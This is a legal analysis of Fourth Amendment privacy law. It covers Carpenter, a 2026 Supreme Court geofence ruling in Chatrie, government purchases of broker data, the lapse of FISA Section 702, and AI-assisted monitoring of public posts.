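Until the 1960s, courts mainly asked whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Court held that agents had conducted a search when they recorded a man's calls with a device on the outside of a phone booth, even though they never entered it. Courts still use the test from Justice Harlan's concurring opinion, which requires that a person actually expect privacy and that society regard that expectation as reasonable. The Court also said that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what someone knowingly exposes to the public.

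Two cases then established the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators obtained a man's cheques and deposit slips from his bank. The Court found no search, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man dialled on his home telephone.

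The Court adopted a similar rule for public movements in *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Officers had used a hidden radio beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court held that this was not a search because the car was in plain view on public roads. The defendant warned that this ruling would let the police watch any citizen at any time. The Court replied that different principles might apply if technology ever made that possible. A year later, in *United States v. Karo*, it held that using a beeper to learn what was inside a private home was a search.

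### Jones and the mosaic theory

The technology had arrived by *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for four weeks. The Court ruled against the police because they had trespassed on the car. Five justices, in two opinions, also thought that such tracking invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, even on public roads. In one of those opinions, Justice Alito reasoned that following a car for weeks had always been so difficult and costly that people could assume nobody was doing it to them.

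This is the mosaic theory, the view that collecting many facts can invade privacy even if observing each one does not. The appeals court in Jones's case had borrowed the term from the government, which argues in national security cases that harmless-looking facts can reveal a secret when someone combines them. An officer who sees Maria's car outside an eye clinic every month for a year can infer that she has a lasting illness, though he would learn little from seeing it there once. The theory brings practical obscurity into constitutional law, which Justice Stevens had not done in the case about Charles Medico's criminal record.

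The theory's weakness is that someone has to decide how many facts make a mosaic. Alito said that four weeks of tracking Jones was surely long enough to be a search, but he did not say when it had become one.

### Carpenter's phone records

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court applied similar reasoning to records a company already held. Mobile phones connect to nearby cell sites, and phone companies log each connection. Police investigating a series of robberies ordered one company to hand over seven days of Timothy Carpenter's records without a warrant, and a second company supplied 127 days. The records placed him near the robberies.

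By five votes to four, the Court held that this was a search and declined to extend the third-party doctrine. It reasoned that a log of everywhere a person has been reveals far more than cheques or dialled numbers. It also reasoned that phone users do not really share their location with the phone company, because the phone creates the records automatically and modern life is hardly possible without a phone.

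The Court also rejected a version of premise 3, that an inference adds only reasoning to lawful inputs. The records were imprecise, so police had to infer where Carpenter had been, and the government argued that this reduced the intrusion. The Court answered that inference does not "insulate" a search. This helps a person whose underlying records are private, but it does not turn an officer's inference from a newspaper into a search.

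The majority in Carpenter said that obtaining seven days of records was a search, and left open whether the police could obtain records for a shorter period without Fourth Amendment scrutiny.

### A robbery in Midlothian

On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and cameras showed that he had approached from a neighbouring church while apparently talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. In June they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to reveal whose phones were in a certain area at a certain time.

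The warrant covered Google's Location History, a service that more than 500 million people worldwide had switched on. It recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, even when the owner was not using the phone. The warrant had three steps:

1. Google provided location data, without names, for every phone it found within 150 metres of the credit union from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. There were 19 users.
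2. The police picked nine of them. Google then supplied two hours of their movements, both inside and outside the circle, still without names.
3. The police picked three of the nine, and Google identified them.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and moved towards a residential area right after it. He asked the trial court to exclude Google's data. The judge thought the warrant plainly unconstitutional but admitted the data because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. On appeal, a three-judge panel decided by majority that there had been no search. The full appeals court then reheard the case and split seven to seven on that question.

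The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a search had occurred. Justice Kagan wrote the majority opinion, which Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson joined. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason, and Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented.

### Why Google's records were private

Kagan began by comparing Chatrie's records with Carpenter's:

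| | Carpenter's phone company records | Google's Location History |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | An area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles | Within about 20 metres |
| Records per day | 101 on average | About 720 |
| Can estimate the floor of a building | No | Yes |

One day of Location History contains about as many readings as a week of Carpenter's records, and two hours contain about 60. Even the smallest area in Carpenter's case was more than 250 times the size of a circle with a 20-metre radius.

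Kagan next argued that the police could reconstruct the past with almost no effort. Officers who tail a car have to choose it beforehand, but with Location History they could wait until a place interested them, such as a crime scene, a protest march or someone's home, and then find out who had been there. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

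Kagan also thought that these records belonged more to the user than the cell-site records in Carpenter did. Few people know that their phone company logs cell sites, and fewer would ask to see the log. Google's users, however, consulted Location History to remember a restaurant or see how far they had walked, and they could edit it. Kagan therefore compared it to a personal journal, and to the e-mails, photographs and calendars that people keep on a company's servers but regard as their own. The Court ruled only on location data, but defendants can use this comparison to argue for protecting other kinds of data.

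### No free hours

The government mainly argued that two hours is too short a time to reveal much about anyone's life. It said that a single stop at a doctor's office does not show why the person went there.

Kagan replied that one visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer can reveal enough, and that officers can choose such places for a geofence. Chatrie's own two hours of location data showed no such visit. But three of the nine people whose movements the police examined at the second step had travelled to or from homes, a school or a hospital.

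She also denied that Fourth Amendment protection had ever depended on quantity. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and the agents in *Katz* recorded just 18 minutes of conversation. A time limit would also be hard to apply. If police could get six hours of data without a warrant, it would be unclear whether an officer could ask for the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then for another six hours starting at 12:30 p.m.

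Kagan's most convincing reply was that taking only two hours of data does little to restrict officers when the database holds a complete record of someone's movements, because they can choose the most useful two hours. She called the brevity of the data more a practical benefit to the government than a limit on its power.

The government conceded that following someone into a private home for two hours would probably be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan thought this concession defeated the government's argument, because officers cannot know in advance where the records will show a person to have been, and whether something is a search cannot depend on what officers find. She distinguished *Knotts* for a similar reason, since the beeper in that case tracked a car on public roads, while a phone goes indoors with its owner.

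### What it means to share data

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine. It argued that Carpenter could not use a phone without creating records, but Chatrie had chosen to switch on Location History, which only about a third of Google's account holders had done. Kerr, a law professor who specialises in the Fourth Amendment, supported the government on this point in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026), but argued that the short duration should not decide whether there had been a search.

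Kagan gave several reasons why the choice did not count as sharing. Google repeatedly asked people to turn the service on, and warned Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not say in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location, or that the police might obtain the data. The government had said that the case would be much closer if 80% of account holders used the service, but Kagan thought popularity was a poor test because people would have to check a company's statistics to know their rights.

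Almost everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an e-mail or saving a photograph, requires them to opt in to something. Kagan concluded that the data were "not truly shared", because people who share information ordinarily want someone else to look at it or use it. Her idea of voluntary disclosure is much narrower than Justice Buckley's in the American Express case. She thought people should be protected partly because they could hardly avoid the exposure.

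In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (2026), privacy specialists Laperruque and Ringrose derive a two-part test from the opinion: whether the data are highly sensitive, and whether the person shared them for the company's own use. The second question does not always have a clear answer. Location History users presumably wanted Google to use their location to recommend restaurants and warn them about traffic. In *Smith*, the caller gave the telephone company the number only so that it could connect the call. If that does not count as sharing either, the Court has undermined *Smith*, one of the two cases on which the third-party doctrine rests, without overruling it.

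### Gorsuch's diary

Gorsuch would have abandoned both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine. He objected that judges have no reliable way to know what privacy Americans expect, and he doubted that most Americans expect no privacy in records held by their banks, doctors or pharmacists. He also asked why tracking Chatrie digitally for two hours was a search when tailing him for two hours would not have been.

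Gorsuch relied instead on the Amendment's text, which protects a person's "papers, and effects". In 1791 "effects" meant personal property of almost any kind. Google's terms described the location data as the user's own information and allowed users to edit, export or delete it. Virginia law also treats computer data as property. Gorsuch concluded that the records were Chatrie's electronic diary, and that Chatrie had not given it up by storing it with Google, just as a driver does not give up his car by handing the keys to a valet.

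This approach gives clearer answers when a contract or statute specifies who owns the data. But it would let companies influence constitutional rights through their terms of service, and it might offer little protection for records that a company makes about a customer and never lets her see. For example, Maria cannot edit or delete a data broker's file on her, and she may not know it exists.

### The dissents

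Alito first objected that the ruling would not affect Chatrie's conviction, because the officers had acted in good faith. It also would not affect many later similar cases, because Google had begun storing Location History on users' own devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data.

On the main question, Alito saw little difference between Google and the bank in *Miller*. Chatrie gave Google his location data in return for a service, and Google used the data for advertising. Alito also pointed to three differences from *Carpenter*. The data covered two hours instead of at least a week, the circle was centred on a public place, and Chatrie could have used his phone normally without Location History.

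Alito also rejected Gorsuch's property argument, writing that even if Chatrie owned the file, he did not own the historical facts in it. If Chatrie had written a memoir of his crimes, Alito argued, the police could have asked his proofreader whether he was at the credit union that day. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the proofreader would be recalling what she had read, while Google copied times and coordinates from the record itself.

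Alito's best objection concerns the cases the majority did not overrule. Card payments can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a donation to a church, and a bank card is nearly as necessary as a phone. He asked whether the police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches, and Kagan did not answer.

Barrett wrote only a paragraph. Unlike Alito, she did not object to *Carpenter* or to hearing the case, but she agreed with him that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in data he had voluntarily disclosed about his public movements.

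### Questions for the lower courts

A search with a valid warrant is lawful, so the Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether this warrant was valid at each step. Chatrie argues that the first step resembled the general warrants the Fourth Amendment was meant to abolish, and that the later steps let the police choose whom to investigate. Jackson and Sotomayor would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unconstitutional. Jackson noted that the officers first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

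The appeals court may also reconsider whether the officers' good faith saves the evidence. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), an analysis from the University of North Carolina, it almost certainly will, and nobody yet knows whether police can write a valid geofence warrant at all. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court may help answer that question, since it agreed in October to review a similar three-step warrant in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Keith Anthony Choice* (2026).

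### Kurtz and the search box

The same Pennsylvania court had already considered whether people have a right to privacy in what they type into Google. In July 2016 a man kidnapped and raped a woman in Northumberland County. The state police suspected he had looked her up beforehand, so they obtained a warrant ordering Google to identify anyone who had searched for her name or address in the week before the attack. According to Donohue (2025) in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz*, Google found 14 internet addresses. One was for John Kurtz's home, where someone had searched for the victim's home address twice a few hours before the attack. The police watched Kurtz, obtained his DNA and matched it to the crime.

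The court upheld his conviction in December 2025. Justice Wecht wrote that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in ordinary, unprotected internet searches. He argued that they can avoid leaving a record, for example by telephoning a restaurant or looking up dinosaurs in a library, and that Google's privacy policy warns users that the company collects data and may give it to the police.

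Only three of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's seven justices adopted this view, though some summaries treat it as the court's ruling. Justice Mundy wrote in her concurrence that she would agree if she had to decide the question, but she thought she did not have to because the police had shown probable cause. Chief Justice Todd (2025) also concurred only in the result. Justice Donohue dissented, relying mainly on the state constitution, which Pennsylvania courts have long read as protecting even bank records. She described a search history as a "virtual current biography" and thought nobody could realistically do without Google.

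Two years earlier, Colorado's highest court reached the opposite result in *People v. Seymour*, relying on the same company's terms of service. In *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025), Kerr criticised both courts for giving those terms so much weight and called the underlying question close.

*Chatrie* makes Wecht's view harder to defend. Visiting a library instead of searching online is like using a paper map instead of a phone, and Kagan gave that sort of alternative little weight. *Chatrie v. United States*, a guide by NACDL, the defence lawyers' association that helped to litigate the case, advises lawyers to challenge rulings like Wecht's and makes the same argument for questions typed into AI chatbots. Courts have not settled the matter. In *Google Fights Las Vegas Warrant Targeting Keyword Search Data*, Barrientos reported in October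 2026 that Google was contesting a keyword warrant in a Nevada murder investigation.

### Four kinds of record

The table applies the reasoning in *Chatrie* to four records about Maria that the police might want. Only the first answer in the last column is reasonably certain.

| Record | Does it reveal a lot? | Did she want others to see or use it? | Is obtaining it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One public post | Sometimes | Yes, anyone | No |
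| Her Google search history | Yes | Only so that Google could answer her | Probably |
| Her loyalty-card purchases | Yes | Yes, the supermarket | Probably not |
| A year of her public posts, compiled by an AI agent | Yes | Yes, anyone, but one post at a time | Probably not |

Her public post about feeling tired after short runs isn't protected, because she meant strangers to read it. An officer with medical training may read it and suspect diabetes without conducting a search. If she showed a post only to friends and one of them passes it to the police, she has probably lost her protection, because the Court has long held that people take that risk when they confide in someone. But if the police demand the post from the social media company, she can argue that the company was only storing it for her, as an e-mail provider stores e-mail.

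Her search history has the strongest claim to Fourth Amendment protection because it may include questions about symptoms that she has not mentioned to anyone. She does share these questions with Google in a sense, since Google has to process them to answer them, but it also has to process her location to show her a map.

The loyalty card records are closer to the bank records in *Miller*. Maria scans her card so that the supermarket will record her purchases and give her a discount. She did not foresee that the receipts would suggest diabetes, and she never meant the police to have them, but the customer in *Miller* did not expect his bank to help investigators either. Nissenbaum would treat the supermarket and the police as different recipients with different norms, but the third-party doctrine, where it still applies, makes no such distinction.

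If Maria uses an app instead of a card, the law may treat the location data and the purchases in her file differently. NC Criminal Law points out that the Starbucks app collects customers' precise location, and that the police would now normally need a warrant to demand it. The list of coffees a customer bought could still fall under *Miller*.

The compiled posts are the hardest case. Maria wrote her posts to be read, whereas Jones did not want anyone to follow his car, and other drivers saw it only because he had to use the roads. That difference probably defeats her claim, even if the agent's report reveals her illness, her routine and the end of a relationship. Her best reply is that she showed people single posts and never expected anyone to combine a year of them. This reply resembles Alito's argument in *Jones* about the cost of following a car, and it has become stronger now that an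 agent can write a full dossier for about $100.

### Whether the mosaic theory survives

*Chatrie* seems at first to leave little room for the mosaic theory, which holds that observations become a search when there are enough of them. Kagan wrote that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of the quantity of information. The theory is no longer needed for phone location, because even a brief record is protected.

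But Kagan's examples all involved things that were private from the start. A rug inside a house and the first minute of a telephone call are each protected, so it makes sense that learning even a little from them counts as a search. The mosaic theory was meant for facts that lack such protection, like a car's position on a public road. If no number of sightings could add up to a search, the police could record every car journey in the country without a warrant. Five justices rejected roughly that conclusion in *Jones*, and Kagan relied on their opinions.

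A different version of the theory could fit both cases. Kagan worried less about the two hours the police obtained than about the complete record they chose them from. On that view, the mosaic is the database, and taking even one piece from it is a search. This would answer Gorsuch's question about tailing, because an officer who follows a car for two hours has no record of where it went last month. Courts would also not have to decide how many sightings are too many.

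Cameras that read number plates would test this version. An officer who notes Maria's plate outside the clinic has not searched anything. If he looks up everywhere a network of cameras has recorded her car all year, he is using records much closer to Location History. NACDL argues that he would need a warrant for this, and Laperruque and Ringrose think it would be illogical to protect people inside a clinic but not as they enter and leave it. However, they acknowledge that Kagan called the public roads in *Knotts* crucial to that decision, which gives the government a good argument that plate readers are different.

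The database version helps Maria less with her posts. An agent that searches the open web for information about one person reads pages that people chose to publish, not a secret record of everyone's movements. A police force that continually copied and indexed everyone's posts would come closer to what Kagan called a "virtual panopticon". Even then, a court would have to accept that people who publish something to the whole world can still reasonably expect the government not to keep and combine it, and *Chatrie* does not go that far.

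## Government purchase of data and monitoring of public posts

After *Chatrie*, police will normally need a warrant to get Google's record of where a person's phone has been. They may not need one to buy similar records from a data broker or to read the person's public posts. American agencies do both on a large scale, and the Fourth Amendment has so far done little to limit either practice.

### What agencies have bought

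Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* lists the main known buyers. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought phone-location data from Babel Street and from Venntel, a subsidiary of Gravy Analytics. The Secret Service also had a contract with Babel Street. Babel Street also sells a tool for searching social media and other open sources, and the FBI bought thousands of licences for it in 2022.

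The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained some of CBP's Venntel files through a freedom of information lawsuit and published them in 2022. The files contained hundreds of thousands of location points, which the ACLU described as a small fraction of what the agency could use.

Location data that the government buys can help solve crimes, but officials can also misuse it. In 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that location records had helped the authorities find a tunnel from Mexico to a closed fast-food restaurant in Arizona. In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had all broken privacy rules when they bought location data, and that one employee had used the data to track co-workers.

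### The intelligence agencies' own report

In January 2022 a panel of advisers gave the Director of National Intelligence a report on commercially available information. The government declassified the report in June 2023. The panel found that the data had intelligence value, but warned that someone could use them for blackmail, stalking or public shaming, and that buyers could often work out whose supposedly anonymous records they held. It recommended that intelligence agencies catalogue their purchases, because they did not know everything they were buying.

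The panel's most important criticism was that intelligence agencies treated data for sale as a kind of publicly available information. Their rules for such information were relatively loose because it used to be fairly harmless, and the panel thought this reasoning was out of date. Brokers now sell details about nearly everyone that an agency could once have obtained only by targeting a particular person, if it could obtain them at all. The panel added that no government could have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, but smartphones had much the same effect.

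This is strong evidence against premise 2, that exposed information carries no privacy interest, because it comes from advisers to the agencies that buy the data. It did not lead to a warrant requirement. In May 2024 the intelligence agencies adopted a policy with extra safeguards for sensitive purchases, but they still approve those purchases themselves.

### "A purchase compels nobody"

The Defense Intelligence Agency stated the government's legal position in a January 2021 memo to Congress, saying it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy or use commercially available data. In *Carpenter*, the police ordered a phone company to hand over records, whereas a broker sells data willingly. The Fourth Amendment does not restrict what private companies collect and sell on their own initiative.

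If advertisers and foreign spies can buy Maria's location history, it seems odd to forbid only her own government from buying it. Older law gives this argument some support. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), a detective bought two magazines in an adult bookshop, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that he had not searched or seized anything, because he had only done what any customer could do.

Jake Laperruque, whose analysis of *Chatrie* appeared in the previous section, answers with a comparison, quoted by Resch, to police who have no warrant for a flat and so pay the landlord $100 for a spare key and walk in. The search is illegal even though the landlord is willing. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1961 that a landlord cannot consent to a search of a tenant's home. One weakness of the comparison is that the flat is the tenant's, while the broker can claim to own its file. That difference could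 matter a great deal to Justice Gorsuch, who looks for a property right, but less to the *Chatrie* majority, who asked what privacy people reasonably expect.

The government's distinction also fits badly with the leading cases. The agents who put a listening device on a phone booth in *Katz* didn't compel anyone, and neither did the officers who attached a tracker to Jones's car. The surveillance in *Katz* was a search because the agents learned something the speaker could expect to keep private.

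Both sides of the dispute over government data purchases can quote *Chatrie*. Early in the opinion, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that police intrude on a phone user's privacy "when they demand the information", which favors the government. A few pages later, it wrote that they do so "when they acquire that information", which would cover a purchase. The Court also rejected the idea that by using their phones in ordinary ways, people share private information that companies can then freely pass on to the government. Justice Alito, in dissent, read the ruling as requiring a warrant whenever police access phone location data from a third party. Defendants will quote him, but a dissenter's account of a ruling is not binding.

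The government's better argument is that Maria tapped "allow" when her weather app asked for her location. The inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service considered that argument in 2021, after the agency had used Venntel's data. He warned that the Supreme Court had doubted in *Carpenter* whether phone users share their location voluntarily, and that courts might have the same doubt about app data. *Chatrie* makes his warning more persuasive, because Google's prompt also failed to tell users that the police might obtain the data.

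The case for requiring a warrant for location records is now stronger than the case against, but it is much weaker for Maria's supermarket receipts. If *Miller* still covers the receipts, the police could demand them without a warrant, and buying them would only save some paperwork.

### Why no court has decided

Resch found no court that had directly decided whether buying location data is a search. One reason is that defendants seldom learn about a purchase. An agency can use bought data as a tip, then watch the suspect or stop his car, and present only the later evidence in court. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, police in the tunnel case attributed the arrest to a traffic stop in their records and did not mention location data.

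People who are never charged have even less chance of finding out. Maria could not easily show that her phone's data was in a file CBP bought, and without that proof a court would probably dismiss her case. Regulators have not solved this problem either, because the Federal Trade Commission's orders against Venntel and Mobilewalla contain exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

Legislators could settle the question by statute. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2025 Montana became the first state to restrict such purchases by its own police and agencies. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill before Congress in 2026, would require a warrant for them.

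### The lapse of Section 702

Supporters of that rule have tried to attach it to the renewal of a different power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Section 702 let intelligence agencies require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When a target writes to someone in Chicago, the agencies collect that message too, and the FBI may later search the collection for an American's name without a warrant.

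Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that a compromise had seemed possible until President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting intelligence director. Democrats who had supported renewal then refused to vote for it.

Collection has continued despite the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain valid until they expire. The intelligence court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March 2026, so the agencies can continue collecting until about 17 March 2027. The lapse did not affect purchases from brokers, which never depended on Section 702.

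After the November elections, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees, wanted to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets. Senator Ron Wyden opposed doing so without major reforms (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to put the renewal into the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Demand Progress, a campaign group, and 26 other organisations urged congressional leaders not to do this (Demand Progress, 2026, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*). They also asked Congress to end government purchases of data from brokers. By 18 November, the negotiators had not decided whether the defence bill would include Section 702.

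According to the Congressional Research Service, H.R. 8035 would extend Section 702 unchanged, and S. 3893 would require a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans. A warrant requirement for these searches would not by itself stop the FBI from buying an American's location history.

### The security case

McDaniel reports that, according to the government, Section 702 material feeds into more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, the power has saved lives. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told McDaniel that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that Congress had been irresponsible to accept an avoidable risk.

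Defenders also point to limits on how the power affects Americans. House Intelligence Committee Democrats stress in a fact sheet that the agencies collect an American's information only when a foreign target communicates with or about that person. FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose about 34% to 7,413 in 2025, which the intelligence director's office called a slight increase.

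These are good reasons to keep collecting foreigners' messages. They are less relevant to whether the FBI should need a warrant to search that collection for an American's messages, because the 60% figure measures the value of the whole collection rather than the value of those searches.

*Section 702*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the searches need no warrant because the government already lawfully owns the information. An FBI agent investigating tax fraud, for example, can get the suspect's tax returns from the tax authorities without a warrant. The institute adds that the intelligence court has ruled four times that such a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law similarly says that calling a search of this data "warrantless" is like calling a microwave oven "unlicensed", which is accurate even though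 nobody needs a licence for one.

The ownership argument applies to the government premise 4, that anyone who has lawfully obtained information is free to use it. The tax example supports this argument less than it seems to, because Congress generally requires a judge's order before investigators can see someone's tax returns for a non-tax crime, even though the government owns those returns. The courts are not unanimous either. In December 2024 a federal judge in Brooklyn ruled in a terrorism case that the FBI should have had a warrant to search Section 702 data for a US resident's messages, though she did not exclude the evidence.

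Foreign governments can buy commercial data about Americans, so American agencies may need to buy it too, to see what an enemy could learn about soldiers or spies. Agencies also argue that a purchase can be faster than a court order and can turn up a suspect nobody had thought of. But police could make the same argument for almost any warrantless search, and the Fourth Amendment already makes an exception for emergencies. The counter-intelligence argument is more persuasive, and a statute could allow that use while forbidding agencies to look up individual Americans. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it kept data from American phones in a separate database and had approved searches of it only five times in two and a half years. On that evidence, a warrant requirement would not have burdened the agency much.

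### Reading what people post

Maria can hardly argue that an officer who reads her open posts has searched anything, for the reasons given in the previous section. Restricting her audience may not help. In *Commonwealth v. Carrasquillo* (2022), a man accepted a Snapchat friend request from a stranger who was an undercover Boston police officer. The officer saw a video of the man with what looked like a gun. Massachusetts's highest court held that the man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in what he had shown to a stranger.

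The same court was more sympathetic to a claim about equal treatment. In *Commonwealth v. Dilworth* (2024), another man whom Boston police had watched on Snapchat asked for records of how they chose their targets. His lawyers had found 20 similar cases, in which 17 of the defendants were Black and three were Hispanic. After prosecutors refused to hand over the records, a judge dismissed the gun charges, and the high court upheld the dismissal. The two rulings are consistent because Dilworth had to show only that there was reason to suspect the police chose whom to watch by race, not that his videos were private.

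A federal appeals court had reasoned in a similar way in *Hassan v. City of New York* (2015). After the September 2001 attacks, New York police watched mosques, restaurants and Muslim student groups, and an officer regularly checked the student groups' websites. Much of what the police watched was open to the public. The court still allowed Muslims in New Jersey to sue because the police had allegedly singled them out for their religion. The city settled in 2018.

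Free speech claims face a different obstacle, because people must show that surveillance has caused them a specific harm or poses a real threat of one. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists sued the Army for keeping files on peaceful protesters, which it had compiled largely from newspapers and public meetings. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the case five to four, holding that people cannot sue just because they know about surveillance and feel discouraged from speaking. *Laird* is therefore a serious problem for Maria if she stops posting about politics because she thinks an agency is reading, but she has a much better case if the agency uses her posts to refuse her a job.

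Local rules sometimes restrict police monitoring more than the Constitution does. In 1978 Memphis settled a lawsuit by agreeing not to gather political intelligence on its residents. In 2018 a federal judge found that the city's police had broken that agreement, partly by watching activists through a fake Facebook account under the name Bob Smith. Because the ruling was based on the agreement, the judge did not need to decide whether anyone's posts were private.

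### A doubtful right to informational privacy

Some lawyers argue that the Constitution also limits the government's power to gather or disclose personal facts, even without a search. The idea comes from *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), a challenge to a New York law under which the state kept a computer record of the names of patients who took certain prescription drugs. The U.S. Supreme Court recognised an interest in avoiding disclosure of personal matters and mentioned the threat from large computerised files. It still upheld the law unanimously, because New York kept the records secure and needed them to detect drug abuse.

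The Court returned to the question in *NASA v. Nelson* (2011). Contract workers at a space laboratory objected to background checks that asked about drug treatment and asked former employers and landlords for any adverse information. Justice Alito assumed, without deciding, that a right to informational privacy existed, then held that the checks did not violate it. Justices Scalia and Thomas would have held that no such right exists.

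Lower courts disagree about whether the right exists and what it covers. The current Supreme Court is also reluctant to recognise rights that the Constitution does not mention. A claimant's best argument would be that the safeguards are weak, since the government won both cases partly because the law limited who could see the records. The finding that a Homeland Security employee had tracked co-workers would be useful evidence of this weakness.

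### Visa holders and immigrants

The government has the most freedom to read posts when it decides which foreigners may enter the country. Since 2019 the State Department has required most visa applicants to list the social media accounts they have used in the past five years. Two documentary film organisations sued, saying that film-makers abroad were censoring themselves, but a federal trial judge dismissed the case in 2023 because courts owe the government great deference on whom to admit.

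In June 2025 the department went further and told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public. This almost contradicts premise 1, that the person gave up the information voluntarily. An applicant who makes a private account public because a consulate told her to exposes it to everyone, including her own government. She does so voluntarily only in the sense that she valued the visa more than her privacy.

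People already in the United States have stronger rights. In 2025 the government arrested several foreign students and academics and tried to deport them over pro-Palestinian speech, and associations of professors sued. At the trial, an official testified that his team had examined more than 5,000 names, most from a website that profiles pro-Palestinian activists, and had written reports on some of them. In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that foreigners lawfully in the country have the same First Amendment rights as citizens and that the policy violated those rights. In January 2026 he limited the remedy to members of the associations that had sued.

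Young's ruling was about arrests and deportations, so *Laird* was less of an obstacle. Three trade unions challenged the monitoring itself in a lawsuit filed in New York in October 2025. They allege that the government uses automated tools to search the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for views it dislikes, and that members have deleted posts and withdrawn from union activities as a result. The second allegation is meant to distinguish the case from *Laird*, because a union that loses active members is itself harmed.

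### What AI adds

In August 2025 the State Department said it was reviewing all 55 million people who held valid US visas. In the study by Chen and colleagues, human experts spent 18 minutes on each person. At that rate, looking up 55 million people would occupy more than 8,000 investigators for a year. The study's agent cost under $3 a person, so using it to look up all 55 million would cost less than $165 million, which a large government could afford.

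Accuracy would be a much greater difficulty. Suppose that one visa holder in 10,000 is dangerous, or 5,500 people in total, and that a system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 550,000 harmless people, and fewer than one flagged person in 100 would be dangerous. Officials could investigate each one before acting, but that would require the labour the system was supposed to save.

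AI also makes purchased data more useful. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a company whose police customers can search pictures from number-plate cameras for phrases such as "white F-150 with a ladder in the back". Federal courts have generally rejected challenges to plate readers. Some judges have warned that linking the cameras together or adding AI could eventually lead to a different ruling, without saying when. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled that it was unconstitutional for Baltimore's police to record much of the city from aeroplanes for 12 hours a day without a warrant. The flights had already ended by then.

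### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026 this issue became part of a public dispute between the Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude the department was using. Anthropic refused to allow the model's use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

In a February statement on Anthropic's position, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. But he pointed out that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and argued that AI could combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. He thought this was legal only because the law had not caught up with the technology.

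The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. The department objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations it could carry out.

Parnell and Amodei may have meant different things by "surveillance". If it means tapping phones without a court order, Parnell was right that it is illegal. Amodei was talking about analysing purchased data, which no court has forbidden, so a promise to obey the law would not rule it out. OpenAI said in March that its own agreement with the department now barred deliberately monitoring Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. The department was apparently willing to accept such a limit from at least one supplier.

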